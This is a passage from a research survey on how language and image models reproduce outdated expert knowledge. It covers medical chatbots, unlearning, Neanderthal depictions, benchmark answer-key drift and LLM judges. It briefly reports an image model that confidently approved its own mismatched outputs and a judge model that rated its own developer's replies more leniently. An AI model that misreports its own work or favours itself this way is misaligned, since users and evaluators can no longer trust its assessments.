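A system can also retrieve the right passage from a document that is out of date. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes ten chatbots for German patients with rheumatic diseases. Each used GPT-4o, drew on the latest valid German guideline for one disease, and was instructed to keep strictly to it. Patients asked 6,291 questions between September 2025 and January 2026.

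One answer stated that no JAK inhibitors, a class of anti-inflammatory drug, were approved for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. In the feedback, a user wrote that two, Rinvoq and Xeljanz, were approved for the disease. The European Union had approved both for it in 2021, but the guideline did not reflect these more recent approvals. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so the model might have given a more current answer without the guideline.

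This was a stale fact rather than an outdated belief, because an approval is a legal fact, but a recommendation in an old guideline could cause the same problem. A judge model rated 79.1 percent of the answers fully correct, 14.9 percent partly correct and 6.0 percent incorrect, but Wilhelmi and colleagues do not count outdated answers separately, so it is hard to say how often they occurred. Keeping such a chatbot current means checking for newer approvals and trial results as well as new editions of the guideline.

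### Telling the model to prefer the new guidance

When a prompt contains both old and new advice, telling the model which to follow is a simple remedy. Zeng and colleagues repeated the full-evidence test on Qwen3-4B, this time instructing the model to prioritize the updated guideline over conflicting or outdated advice. The share of answers that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, and the share that mixed incompatible parts of the old and new recommendations fell from 4.5 to 2.7 percent. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2 to 82.6 percent.

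Full incorporation rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 percent, which could easily be chance. This makes sense if most incomplete answers leave something out, because a model can follow an instruction to prefer the new guideline and still omit some of its conditions. The prompt worked reasonably well against outdated advice, removing about a quarter of the cases. The researchers tried it only on one small model, which already had the right passages.

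### Training on contrasts

Developers can also change the model's weights so that it gives current advice without any documents. Huang, Quan and colleagues tested a way of doing this with American cancer guidelines in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (August 2026). They asked Qwen3-4B whether each current recommendation was correct. When the model answered no, they recorded what it would recommend instead and had it explain the difference. They used another model to turn these contrasts into training questions.

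The researchers compared four question formats for training the model. The most successful was extended matching, where several patient cases share one list of possible answers, so the model has to tell similar recommendations apart. They then asked the model to classify the stage of each cancer in 1,992 cases from an American cancer registry. Training with extended matching raised accuracy from 57.6 to 64.8 percent, while the other three formats raised it to between 61.5 and 62.7 percent. Much larger models with no extra training scored about the same as the model trained with extended matching, including GPT-5.4 at 65.1 percent.

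Other remedies did less well on the same model. Two retrieval systems reached about 60 percent. One method of editing individual facts reached 63.8 percent, but it lowered the model's score on a separate test of conversations with clinicians from 0.247 to 0.099. Training on extended matching instead raised that score slightly, from 0.247 to 0.263.

The "old" side of each contrast is whatever the model recommended, which may never have appeared in any guideline. The training therefore corrects wrong answers in general, including outdated ones. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on cancers whose staging rules had changed often and by 6.3 points on most of the others. If the training mainly replaced outdated beliefs, that gap should be much larger.

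All four formats included the contrast, so comparing them shows that format matters but not whether the contrast does. To test the contrast, Huang and colleagues would need a model trained on the current recommendations alone.

Some indirect evidence suggests that training on extended matching weakened the model's old answers. Only 43.8 percent of an older set of lung cancer questions still matched the latest guideline. After the training, the model's score on this set fell from 32.7 to 23.2 percent, as one would expect if it had stopped giving the old answers. But another editing method lowered the score further, to 20.8 percent, while barely improving cancer staging. A lower score on an outdated test can also mean that the method has damaged the model.

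### Removing a claim from a model

A more drastic remedy is to make the model forget the old claim. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan tested this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (August 2026), using claims from computer science, medicine and retracted papers. The retracted set had 141 claims from 91 papers that were in OLMo's training data and that journals later withdrew. The researchers generated up to eight questions about each claim in different formats. They trained the model to forget the answers to some of the questions and used the rest to check whether it had forgotten the claim itself.

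One of the researchers' methods, gradient difference, adjusts the model's weights to make the targeted answers less likely while protecting the answers to other questions. For the retracted claims, OLMo's accuracy fell from 87.9 to 44.6 percent on the targeted questions, but only from 84.6 to 78.5 percent on other questions about the same claims. The model had mostly lost the ability to answer particular questions and could still reproduce the claims when the researchers asked differently.

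The forgetting spread further when they swapped the two groups, with accuracy on the untargeted questions falling from 87.9 to 54.9 percent. But OLMo's accuracy also fell, from 87.3 to 68.3 percent, on separate questions about earlier research that it was supposed to remember. So at least some of the apparent forgetting was probably general damage to the model.

A different method had a stronger effect on Llama 3 8B. Its accuracy on the targeted questions about retracted claims fell from 84.6 to 33.1 percent, and on the untargeted ones from 76.2 to 12.8 percent. But its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell, from 64.8 to 51.1 percent. The 12.8 percent is suspiciously low. Many of the questions are true-or-false or multiple choice, so a model that had forgotten the claims should still score higher by guessing. Llama may have learned to avoid the correct answers or stopped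 giving usable ones. Paul and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion weights, so these methods might behave differently on larger ones.

Removing information from a model, even perfectly, would be a better remedy for a fabricated result than for an outdated belief. Removing the fact that reviewers once found too little evidence on antibiotics would not add their later finding of a small benefit. It would also leave the model unable to answer questions about past practice.

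## Outdated knowledge in images

The tests described so far all use text. An image generator can also reproduce a view that experts have abandoned, but testers have to infer that view from what the picture shows.

### What a picture commits itself to

A picture of a Neanderthal has to show some posture, some amount of hair and some tools, even if the illustrator doesn't know what is accurate. Neanderthals were an extinct group of humans who lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago, and nobody knows how hairy they were because hair almost never survives in the ground. A writer can say so or leave hair out, but an illustrator has to draw either smooth skin or a pelt, and viewers may take either one as fact.

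A picture can therefore do nearly nothing except assert what it shows, whereas text can take other stances. Human illustrators have found some ways around this. An essay in Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, cites the archaeological illustrator Simon James, who noted that artists put clouds of smoke over the parts of a scene that nobody knows about. AI-generated pictures tend to make evidence and invention look equally polished, and the essay's author, a digital archaeologist, argues that viewers cannot tell which is which.

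A caption can add the uncertainty missing from a picture, but the caption is easily lost when people share the picture. Testers can also generate many pictures from one prompt. If a model draws thick body hair in 50 of 100 pictures, the variation shows some uncertainty, but a user who asks for only one picture won't see it.

Outdated details in an image matter most when the viewer knows little about the subject. In *I Recall the Past* (2025), participants used an image generator to illustrate cultural heritage they knew well and heritage they did not. They kept correcting the pictures of familiar heritage, but made fewer changes to the others and accepted more of the details the AI had added.

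### When an old look is an error

An image of a stooping Neanderthal is correct if the user asked for a museum display from the 1920s but wrong if they asked for a textbook illustration. Most prompts specify neither, so a tester has to decide what the user could reasonably expect.

A picture can look old because of its medium without presenting an outdated belief. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) gave three diffusion models prompts that named a period but no style, such as "a person listening to music in the 17th century". Stable Diffusion XL made 93 percent of its 17th-century pictures look like engravings. For the 1910s and 1930s, all three models produced mostly black-and-white pictures (73 to 82 percent). A grey picture of a street in 1930 follows a convention and doesn't imply that the street was grey. The researchers accept that such defaults are not factual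 errors, but they think the defaults can reinforce stereotypes about the past.

Changing the prompt can help show whether an image reflects a convention or a belief. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić prompted Stable Diffusion XL to make photorealistic pictures and avoid black and white. The share of engravings among its 17th-century pictures fell only from 93 to 83 percent, and the dominant style for the 1930s changed from black and white to painting. Evidently, the model can keep following a convention even when the prompt rules it out. If a Neanderthal's stoop disappears when the user asks for current science, the model could already draw the newer view. If the stoop remains, the model may lack the newer view or may be following a strong convention.

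The opposite problem also occurs, when modern things appear in pictures in older styles. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) describes a picture in the manner of Pieter Bruegel the Elder with a van in the middle, and an Impressionist seaside with women in bikinis. It treats both as anachronisms. Most users would probably agree, but a prompt that names a style does not always ask for its period. A painter today could put a van in a Bruegel-style village on purpose.

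### The Neanderthal study

Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, tested whether generated pictures and texts match current or older scholarship. They chose Neanderthals because expert opinion about them has changed greatly. Descriptions from the 1860s compared parts of the skull to a chimpanzee's, and museum displays in the early twentieth century showed hunched, brutish figures. The stoop came largely from Marcellin Boule's reconstruction of one arthritic skeleton shortly before the First World War. In 1957 William Straus and A. J. E. Cave re-examined the skeleton and concluded that Neanderthals stood upright. Specialists still disagree about how sophisticated Neanderthal behaviour was.

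Magnani and Clindaniel generated 400 pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. One prompt asked for an "image depicting a day in the life of a neandertal, digital art", and a second added that the image should be based on expert knowledge. DALL-E 3 normally rewrites a prompt into a longer description before drawing, so the researchers ran each prompt 100 times with rewriting and 100 times with an instruction to use the prompt unchanged. They also had GPT-3.5 write 200 one-paragraph descriptions of a Neanderthal's day, half of them after telling it that it was an expert.

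The researchers took their scholarly comparison from JSTOR, a digital library of academic publications. Only 378 articles were available in full, most of them from 1927 or earlier because their American copyright had expired. They therefore used 2,063 abstracts published between 1923 and 2023.

To compare pictures with abstracts, they used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. Its training gives a picture and a matching caption embeddings that point in similar directions. For two embeddings a and b,

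cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For each year, the researchers calculated the average distance between the generated material and that year's abstracts. They then averaged the 20 closest years, a quarter of the years that had abstracts, to get the material's "age".

GPT-3.5's texts were closest to the early 1960s, when abstracts often covered human ecology, culture and nature. DALL-E 3's pictures were closest to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when genetics, language and links to modern humans were common subjects. The rewritten prompts matched the early 1970s. With rewriting, pictures from the plain prompt matched a slightly earlier year on average (1985.55 compared with 1987.4), but the difference is too small to mean much.

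The researchers also grouped the abstracts by subject and matched the generated texts and pictures to these groups. Of the texts from the plain prompt, 82 percent fitted none of the narrower groups, compared with 51 percent of those from the expert prompt. Most of the remaining texts fitted a group about toolmaking. Only 17 percent of the pictures fell outside every group, and most were closest to abstracts about inferring behaviour from fossils.

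### What the dates measure

Magnani and Clindaniel expected up-to-date material to score close to 2023, but their scale cannot go that high. Each score is the average of 20 different years, so even a text that most closely matched the 20 years from 2004 to 2023 would score 2013.5.

A score in the middle of the scale is also hard to interpret. If the generated material had no relation to any period, its 20 closest years would be a random draw from the roughly 80 years with abstracts. Their average would be about 1973 if the missing years were spread evenly across the century and about 1984 if they all came at the start, give or take about ten years in each case. Most of the missing years are probably early ones, in which case the pictures' dates are what chance would produce. Chance alone is a less likely explanation for dates in the early 1960s.

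The number of abstracts per year might explain it better. In the groups that the generated material fell into, at least three quarters of the abstracts came out after the latest date estimated for that material, so the earlier years have few abstracts each. An average over three abstracts can fall much further from the middle than an average over sixty. The closest years will therefore tend to be those with few abstracts, which are mostly old, so almost anything could seem older than it is.

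The texts may also match older abstracts because of their plain wording. In the most typical text from the plain prompt, a Neanderthal wakes in a cozy cave, hunts a wild boar, shares it with the family and goes to bed content. A recent abstract is more likely to discuss ancient DNA or isotope ratios. A children's book about Neanderthals written by a specialist today would use much the same words as GPT-3.5, and CLIP might date it to the 1960s too. Most of the plain-prompt texts also fitted no scholarly group. Since they don't closely resemble any abstracts, the nearest decade may be a poor guide to what they claim. More of the expert-prompt texts fitted a group, perhaps because their content was better, but telling a model that it is an expert also encourages a more academic tone.

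The researchers could help settle this by testing whether the same method recovers the publication years of real abstracts, and by using it to date a plain account that a specialist has just written. They report neither test, and they describe the measure as exploratory. The standard version of CLIP also processes only the first 77 tokens of a text, so unless the researchers split the abstracts into pieces, they were mostly comparing opening sentences.

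Some independent evidence suggests that CLIP handles time poorly. In *TempViz*, Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher (2026) had people judge whether generated pictures matched the date or season in their prompts, then compared those judgements with CLIP's similarity scores. The correlation was −0.03, effectively zero. This is a reason for caution about dating pictures by comparing them with abstracts, though the result doesn't carry over directly, because *TempViz* used a different version of CLIP and compared each picture with its own prompt.

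### What the Neanderthal pictures show

The visible details are better evidence than the dates because anyone can check them without CLIP. According to Magnani and Clindaniel, most of the pictures showed slightly stooped figures with a lot of body hair. The faces jutted forward, and the brow ridges were heavier and the skulls lower than in any known Neanderthal. These figures look like drawings from the early twentieth century, but CLIP dated the pictures to the late 1980s, when the case for an upright posture had already been made 30 years earlier. A date of 1987 therefore does not mean that a picture shows what specialists thought in 1987.

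The stoop is the clearest outdated belief in the pictures. The thick hair, which older illustrators also drew, is closer to treating an open question as settled, since the evidence doesn't establish how hairy Neanderthals were. Some pictures also contained thatched roofs, ladders, glass vessels and metal tools, which appeared tens of thousands of years after the Neanderthals. Archaeologists never believed that Neanderthals made glass, so a glass jar is an anachronism but not an outdated belief. It may come from a general idea of "primitive" life that mixes many periods.

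All four pictures that the researchers chose as typical had muscular men in the foreground, and only one, made from an expert prompt, included a small child. The bias is visible only across the set, where women and children hardly appear, since it isn't wrong for a single picture to show a Neanderthal man. Archaeologists have criticised the same bias in human-made illustrations for decades.

The researchers looked most closely at those four pictures, the ones nearest to the average of each set. They describe the rest in general terms and do not report how many of the 400 figures stooped. A count by specialists who did not know which prompt produced each picture would be stronger evidence.

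Asking for expert knowledge seems to have helped when DALL-E 3 was allowed to rewrite the prompt. The Neanderthals in those images had less body hair and more modern faces, so at least part of the old look was a default that the model could avoid. But the improvement may have come from the rewriting, since one rewritten expert prompt specified a robust body, a heavy brow ridge and clothes made of hides. When a system rewrites prompts, outdated beliefs can come from the rewritten text as well as from the image model.

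The texts contained fewer obvious mistakes. The Neanderthals in them used only stone, hide and wood, and kept fires going but did not light them. The plain prompt produced mostly caves and hunting, while the expert prompt added plant foods, open-air shelters and child-rearing. In one text from the expert prompt, the men hunted and the women gathered plants, a division of labour that archaeologists dispute. Reading the texts for such claims would probably reveal more about outdated beliefs than measuring the texts' distance from old abstracts.

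### Newer image models

GPT-3.5 and DALL-E 3 are now old. Magnani and Clindaniel posted their code in May 2024, about a year and a half before the article came out, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. *Can Image Models Imagine Time?* (2026), for example, cites GPT Image 2 and a version of ChatGPT's image tool with a "thinking mode". Nobody appears to have repeated the Neanderthal study with a 2026 model, so it is unclear whether current systems still draw the stoop.

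Some newer models reason about a prompt before drawing and check the result afterwards, which might catch an outdated detail. These checks are not very reliable so far. *Banana100* (2026) examined the reasoning summaries of Google's Nano Banana Pro and found that the model usually approved its own pictures with full confidence, even when they did not match the prompt at all. It rarely detected a mismatch and tried again.

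### Knowing what belongs to a period

Several larger studies test whether image models avoid anachronisms, which is a different skill from following current expert consensus. An archaeologist in 1920 would have known that Neanderthals had no glass, but would still have drawn them with a stoop, which experts now reject.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić's study is the largest, with 30,000 pictures. They combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st, and had Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell each make ten pictures of every combination. For every prompt, a language model listed likely anachronisms, such as headphones in an 18th-century music scene. A vote among three models that can read images determined whether each anachronism was in the picture.

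Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with anachronisms in 20 percent of its 19th-century pictures and 25 percent of its 1930s pictures. Modern clothing was the most common anachronism. Headphones and similar devices were rarer overall, but they nearly always appeared when the language model proposed them for a prompt. This suggests that "listening to music" influenced the picture more than "18th century" did. The voting agreed with human judgement 75 percent of the time, so the true rates could be noticeably higher or lower.

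Holtermann and colleagues wrote 7,940 prompts about landscapes, animals, buildings, maps and artworks at particular times. They tested five models and had two people judge 500 of the pictures. No model got the time right in more than 75 percent of pictures in any category, and accuracy was as low as 15 percent for historical maps. FLUX.1 produced the fewest visible flaws, with 87 percent of its pictures free of them, but it got the time right in only 38 percent, compared with 46 percent for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers left people out to avoid stereotypes, so the test did not cover depictions of Neanderthals.

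Other studies test models that read images instead of making them. In *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about 1,600 Indian artefacts, from prehistoric pottery to modern objects. The best of ten models, GPT-5.2, answered 58.7 percent correctly, compared with 12.8 percent for guessing. It scored 92.1 percent at naming materials that did not yet exist, but only 37.2 percent at putting four artefacts in order of age. It seems to have relied partly on wear, since it ranked a well-preserved Bronze Age seal as younger than a weathered sculpture from many centuries later.

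*AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) inserts a modern object, such as a drone or a traffic cone, into copies of real photographs from 1870 to 1929. Its 1,600 pairs of original and altered photographs test whether a model recognises the object and whether it then judges the scene to be inconsistent with the period. Models that recognised the object did not always reject the scene. Among pictures where the model had recognised the object, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 92.2 percent and GPT-4o 73.8 percent. Llama 3.2 11B rejected only 22.8 percent, although it was the best at spotting the objects in most countries' photographs.

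In a follow-up on difficult pictures, the researchers asked six models to give the evidence for their answers. The models mentioned the inserted object in 94 percent of their correct answers but in only 9 percent of their wrong ones. So in most of the wrong answers, a model that could identify a drone when asked about it did not take the drone into account. Although nobody has tested this directly, something similar could happen with outdated beliefs, where a model that can describe the current view in words still draws the old one.

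*MINED* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing for outdated beliefs, but it tests for outdated facts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues showed 15 models pictures of people and organisations and asked questions such as which club a footballer plays for. When the question asked for the current answer, the best model, GPT-4.1, was right 37.6 percent of the time. When the question gave a date, its score rose to 80.9 percent. Some of the current answers that were missed may have become true only after the training cutoff.

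None of these five studies tests whether models repeat outdated expert views. Historians never believed that 18th-century people wore headphones, and the correct map of Europe in 1938 depends on the borders that year. Ranjan and colleagues come closest, since scholars do revise the dates of artefacts, but they removed every object with a disputed date and did not include older datings as wrong options. The Neanderthal study is the only one here that compares images with scholarship that has changed, and its measurements are the least reliable.

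Two further studies concern an outlook that scholars have abandoned. In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,800 captions that Midjourney generated for photographs of "human zoos", 19th- and 20th-century exhibitions of colonised people, and described the results as disturbing. Hellmann's *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* (2025) reports a similar problem in generated pictures of the past. Many 19th-century anthropologists ranked peoples from "savage" to "civilised", so a caption that applies those terms to people, rather than quoting them, repeats something experts once taught. But popular writing and advertising used the same terms, and neither study was designed to find out which source a model's output reflects.

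### Video

Researchers do not seem to have tested generated video for outdated expert views, although some museum and education projects already use AI to animate extinct animals. A video of a Neanderthal has to show things a picture does not, including how he walks, how fast he moves and what sounds he makes. It could also show whether a stooped man is bending down to pick up a stone or cannot stand up straight, which can be unclear in the still pictures.

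## How evaluators decide which answer is correct

To test a model against expert opinion, a tester has to reduce reviews, guidelines and arguments to an answer key, often with one answer per question. The tester must choose a source, word the claim, set a date, assign a label and score the reply. A mistake at any of these steps can make a model look more or less current than it is.

### From expert opinion to one entry in a key

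TruthfulQA, a popular test with 817 questions, has examples of most of these mistakes. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 405B answer the test's questions at length and studied the cases where the model disagreed with the answer key.

Some answer key entries rest on doubtful sources. One says there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, but Bang and colleagues cite conflicting research. A poor source can also favour an outdated model. A tester who mistook Cochrane's 2006 abstract on antibiotics for the latest one would mark the old answer correct, and one who relied on the CDC's rewritten page would mark a correct answer about vaccines and autism wrong.

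The wording of the claim causes other errors. One question asks in which Asian countries "weed" is legal, and the answer in the key is that recreational use is illegal in all of them. The question doesn't mention recreational use, so a model that named a country with legal medical cannabis would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

The same entry was also out of date for a time. Thailand decriminalised cannabis after TruthfulQA came out and later reversed course. In between, a model with current information would have scored worse on it than one with old information.

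A label can be too coarse, like the "supported" for antibiotics in MedChangeQA, which makes a cautious answer count as outdated.

Scoring, the last step, can go wrong even when the answer key is right. TruthfulQA's usual method, MC1, scores the model without having it write an answer. The tester adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the words of each listed answer and counts the highest total as the model's choice. A false answer in the model's usual style can therefore beat a true one in an unfamiliar style. Bang and colleagues estimate that more than 200 of the answers MC1 marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been correct. Most of these researchers work at Meta, which makes Llama, so an independent count would be more convincing.

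### Measuring how far a key has aged

Dates are the easiest of the five steps to check on a large scale, because a program can look up current facts. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023 (TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware). A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. In July 2025 a search program looked up the current answers, and the researchers compared them with the benchmarks' answer keys and with the replies of eight models from 2023 and 2024.

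For question i, let yᵢ be the answer in the key, yᵢ* the current answer and ŷᵢ the model's answer. The three measures cover only the time-sensitive questions:

- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of questions where yᵢ ≠ yᵢ*, so the key is out of date.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share where ŷᵢ = yᵢ* but ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ, so the model loses a mark for a current answer.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is the share where ŷᵢ = yᵢ* minus the share where ŷᵢ = yᵢ. It is positive if the model agrees with current facts more often than with the key.

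Suppose a test has five questions about an invented town:

| Question | Key | Current fact | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the mayor? | Ito | Ito | Ito |
| How many schools are there? | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| What is the tallest building? | The mill | The hospital | The mill |
| Who owns the football club? | Lund | Berg | Berg |
| What is the speed limit in the centre? | 50 | 50 | 30 |

The answer key is out of date on the schools, the building and the club, so the Dataset Drift Score is 3/5, or 60 percent. The model loses marks for current answers about the schools and the club, so the Evaluation Misleading Rate is 2/5, or 40 percent. The model's answers match the current facts on three questions and the key on two, so the Temporal Alignment Gap is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points.

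The gap is smaller than the misleading rate because the model also gains a mark for an outdated answer about the building. In general, the misleading rate minus the gap is the share of answers that match an outdated entry. Jiang and colleagues do not report this share, but subtracting their figures gives about 7.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions and 20 percent for Llama 3.1 8B on BoolQ's.

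### Testing the drift figures

Jiang and colleagues report that between 24.19 percent (Natural Questions) and 63.78 percent (BoolQ) of the time-sensitive answers were out of date. Both figures are probably copying errors, because they match, to two decimal places, the share of questions in those two tests that one model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered correctly according to current facts.

The published figures also conflict with the paper's other results. On about 61 percent of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini's answer matched both the answer key and the current fact, so the key can be out of date on at most 39 percent. On Natural Questions, its answer matched one but not the other 35 percent of the time. The key and the current fact must differ in those cases, so the key is out of date at least 35 percent of the time. These limits could be slightly off, because the model that compared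 the answers was wrong 3 percent of the time, but not by enough to explain the conflict.

The other three scores are 28.26 percent for SelfAware, 36.88 percent for TruthfulQA and 37.05 percent for TriviaQA. It is therefore safer to summarize the drift as roughly 30 to 40 percent, though Natural Questions could be higher. The corrected figures give little evidence that older tests have drifted much further than newer ones. One reason may be that SelfAware reuses questions from older datasets. Its answer key still lists China as the most populous country.

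All these percentages cover only time-sensitive questions, which make up 2 percent of TriviaQA and 20 percent of TruthfulQA. Outdated entries are therefore less than 1 percent of all TriviaQA questions and about 7 percent of all TruthfulQA questions. The largest effect on a model's overall score was on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4o-mini lost about 4.5 points for giving current answers.

The search program also made mistakes. Reviewers accepted 89.52 percent of the 105 answers they checked. A wrong answer from the program will usually differ from a correct answer key and be counted as drift. If about one in ten of the program's answers were wrong in this way, TriviaQA's true drift would be closer to 30 percent than 37.

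Most of the questions are also about facts that have changed, such as populations and office holders, so the drift scores are a poor measure of how many entries are based on outdated beliefs.

BoolQ raises a further difficulty because its questions normally come with a passage. When the researchers included the passage, GPT-4o-mini's Temporal Alignment Gap fell from 4.44 to −14.89 points because the model followed the old text. But BoolQ tests reading comprehension, so the answer in the passage is arguably the correct one.

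### Why "refuted" and "not enough evidence" are confused

Choosing the right label is harder than checking a date. Vladika and colleagues found that some of their labels confused "refuted" with "not enough information." These mix-ups are common elsewhere, and some begin in the research papers.

If a trial finds a risk ratio of 1.0 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.5, the treatment might more than halve the risk or more than double it, so the trial doesn't show whether it works. If another trial finds the same ratio with an interval from 0.95 to 1.05, a large effect is very unlikely. Neither result is statistically significant, and a careless summary would describe both as "no effect". *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for health officials, lists this as a common mistake. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal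 cognition research* found that 18 of 63 statements about such results in abstracts (29 percent) were claims of no effect. A labeller who works from abstracts may copy the error.

A reporting convention can cause the same confusion. *High protein intake on later outcomes in preterm children* described any effect with very low certainty as "little or no difference". A labeller would probably read that as "refuted", although the evidence was too weak to show whether there was a difference.

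Datasets also define the labels differently. *FEVER* (2018), which checks claims against Wikipedia, required explicit evidence to refute a claim. *FEVEROUS* (2021) dropped that requirement because it led to counter-intuitive verdicts. *AVeriTeC* (2023) lets annotators choose "refuted" without direct evidence if a claim is extremely unlikely. In one of its examples, an annotator may reject the claim that a woman is secretly Canadian because her life is well documented, she lives in Spain, and nothing connects her to Canada. The same claim would count as "not enough information" under the *FEVER* rule.

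The label "not enough information" may describe only the sentence paired with a claim, not the state of knowledge. *Check-COVID* (2023) creates such items by pairing a claim with a sentence that annotators had not chosen as evidence, even though another sentence in the same abstract may settle the claim. A label made this way can never go out of date, whereas new trials could change the Cochrane reviewers' verdict that the existing trials together provide too little evidence.

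People find it difficult to separate "refuted" from "not enough information" even with clear rules. In *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022), the most common mistake was treating a different fact as a contradiction, such as rejecting "Prague opened a new museum" because Prague had opened a new cinema. In *HoVer* (2020), another annotator relabeled 100 claims, and only 63 percent of the labels matched the originals. *HoVer* merged the two labels into "not supported". This is sensible for checking Wikipedia claims, but a test of outdated beliefs that did the same couldn't detect any shift from "nobody knows" to "it doesn't work".

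Model judges can be too quick or too cautious in calling a claim false. *LLMpedia* (2026) had to instruct its judge explicitly that evidence that doesn't mention a claim does not contradict it, because the judge otherwise counted such claims as false. The judge in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) was sometimes too cautious. Given evidence that a story came from a satirical site, it answered that the passages did not address the event itself, while the annotators had marked the story as refuted.

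### Revisions that change only part of an answer

The WHO's old advice to treat adults with cirrhosis for hepatitis B is still correct, but incomplete since the 2024 guideline. Labeling it "supported" would hide the change, while labeling it "refuted" would suggest that adults with cirrhosis no longer need treatment. *FEVEROUS* makes choosing between these labels harder because it counts a claim as supported only if there is evidence for every part, but as refuted if there is evidence against any one part.

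Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by using their three separate measures. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) instead split an answer into small claims and label each one. For each false claim, their annotators mark the shortest stretch of text that would have to change to make it true. This method works well when a model states an old threshold, but it misses omissions, because an answer that recommends treatment for adults with cirrhosis and mentions no other group contains no false claim.

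### How far judges and specialists agree

To check a model judge, researchers usually compare a sample of its decisions with those of people. They often report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means complete agreement.

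*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies that used model judges. Raw agreement between the judges and experts ranged from 66 to 96 percent, with a median of 83, in the 13 studies for which the review compares it. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies that reported it. One judge had 80 percent raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.59, because it would have agreed with the experts about half the time by chance.

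The figures also depend on whether "agreement with experts" means agreeing with at least one expert or with the majority. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority only 51 percent of the time.

Judges do best on narrow questions. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge agreed with trained annotators on 95.37 percent of 3,864 specific checklist items. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* recommends testing a judge on each criterion separately. This seems right, because a judge that can spot a wrong dose may still misjudge how an answer expresses uncertainty.

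Hedges distinguish a suitably cautious answer about weak evidence from an overconfident one, but there is reason to doubt that evaluators judge them consistently. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. Four judges then decided whether each reply showed appropriate uncertainty. The judges' kappa was 0.65, compared with 0.47 for two independent clinicians who assessed a sample of 50 replies.

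The judges' closer agreement with each other did not make them more accurate. They approved 66 to 84 percent of the replies in the sample, while the stricter clinician approved 52 percent and the more lenient one 70 percent. The stricter clinician rejected about one in four of the replies that all four judges approved. The sample is small, and some of the shortened messages were still answerable, so part of the disagreement may come from unclear cases.

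A judge may also favour its own developer's model. GPT-5.5 rated 14 percent of its own replies as overconfident, while the other three judges rated an average of 30 percent of them that way. GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall, which explains part of the difference.

Specialists are also an imperfect standard. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models agreed with the original expert panel more closely than a second human panel did, though the second panel scored only 30 cases. A tester therefore needs to know how often specialists agree with each other before counting a judge's disagreements with them as errors.

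### When the models reject the key

Ordinary mistakes in answer keys are common too. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, audited 69,168 test questions and removed 5.3 percent of them, about half because at least two judges found the listed answer wrong. It removed 18.2 percent of the questions in one medical test.

One way to find such mistakes is to look for questions where capable models disagree with the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tried this with 114 models and seven tests. For each question, they estimated how the chance P of matching the key changes with a model's general ability θ:

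P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number b is the question's difficulty and a is how steeply P changes with ability. P approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the curve twice, with d = 1 and with d = 0, and flagged a question if d = 0 fitted better, meaning that stronger models were less likely to match the key. After weighing the judgements of several strong models, GPT-5.4 classified 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious labels as wrong.

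Land and Bikel's audit treats unanimous disagreement between models and an answer key as a warning sign that the key may be wrong. This could backfire in a test of outdated beliefs, because capable models can share an old answer, as every model in Epstein's test did on a vaccine question. The audit would then flag a correct entry, and a model acting as referee might side with the outdated answer.

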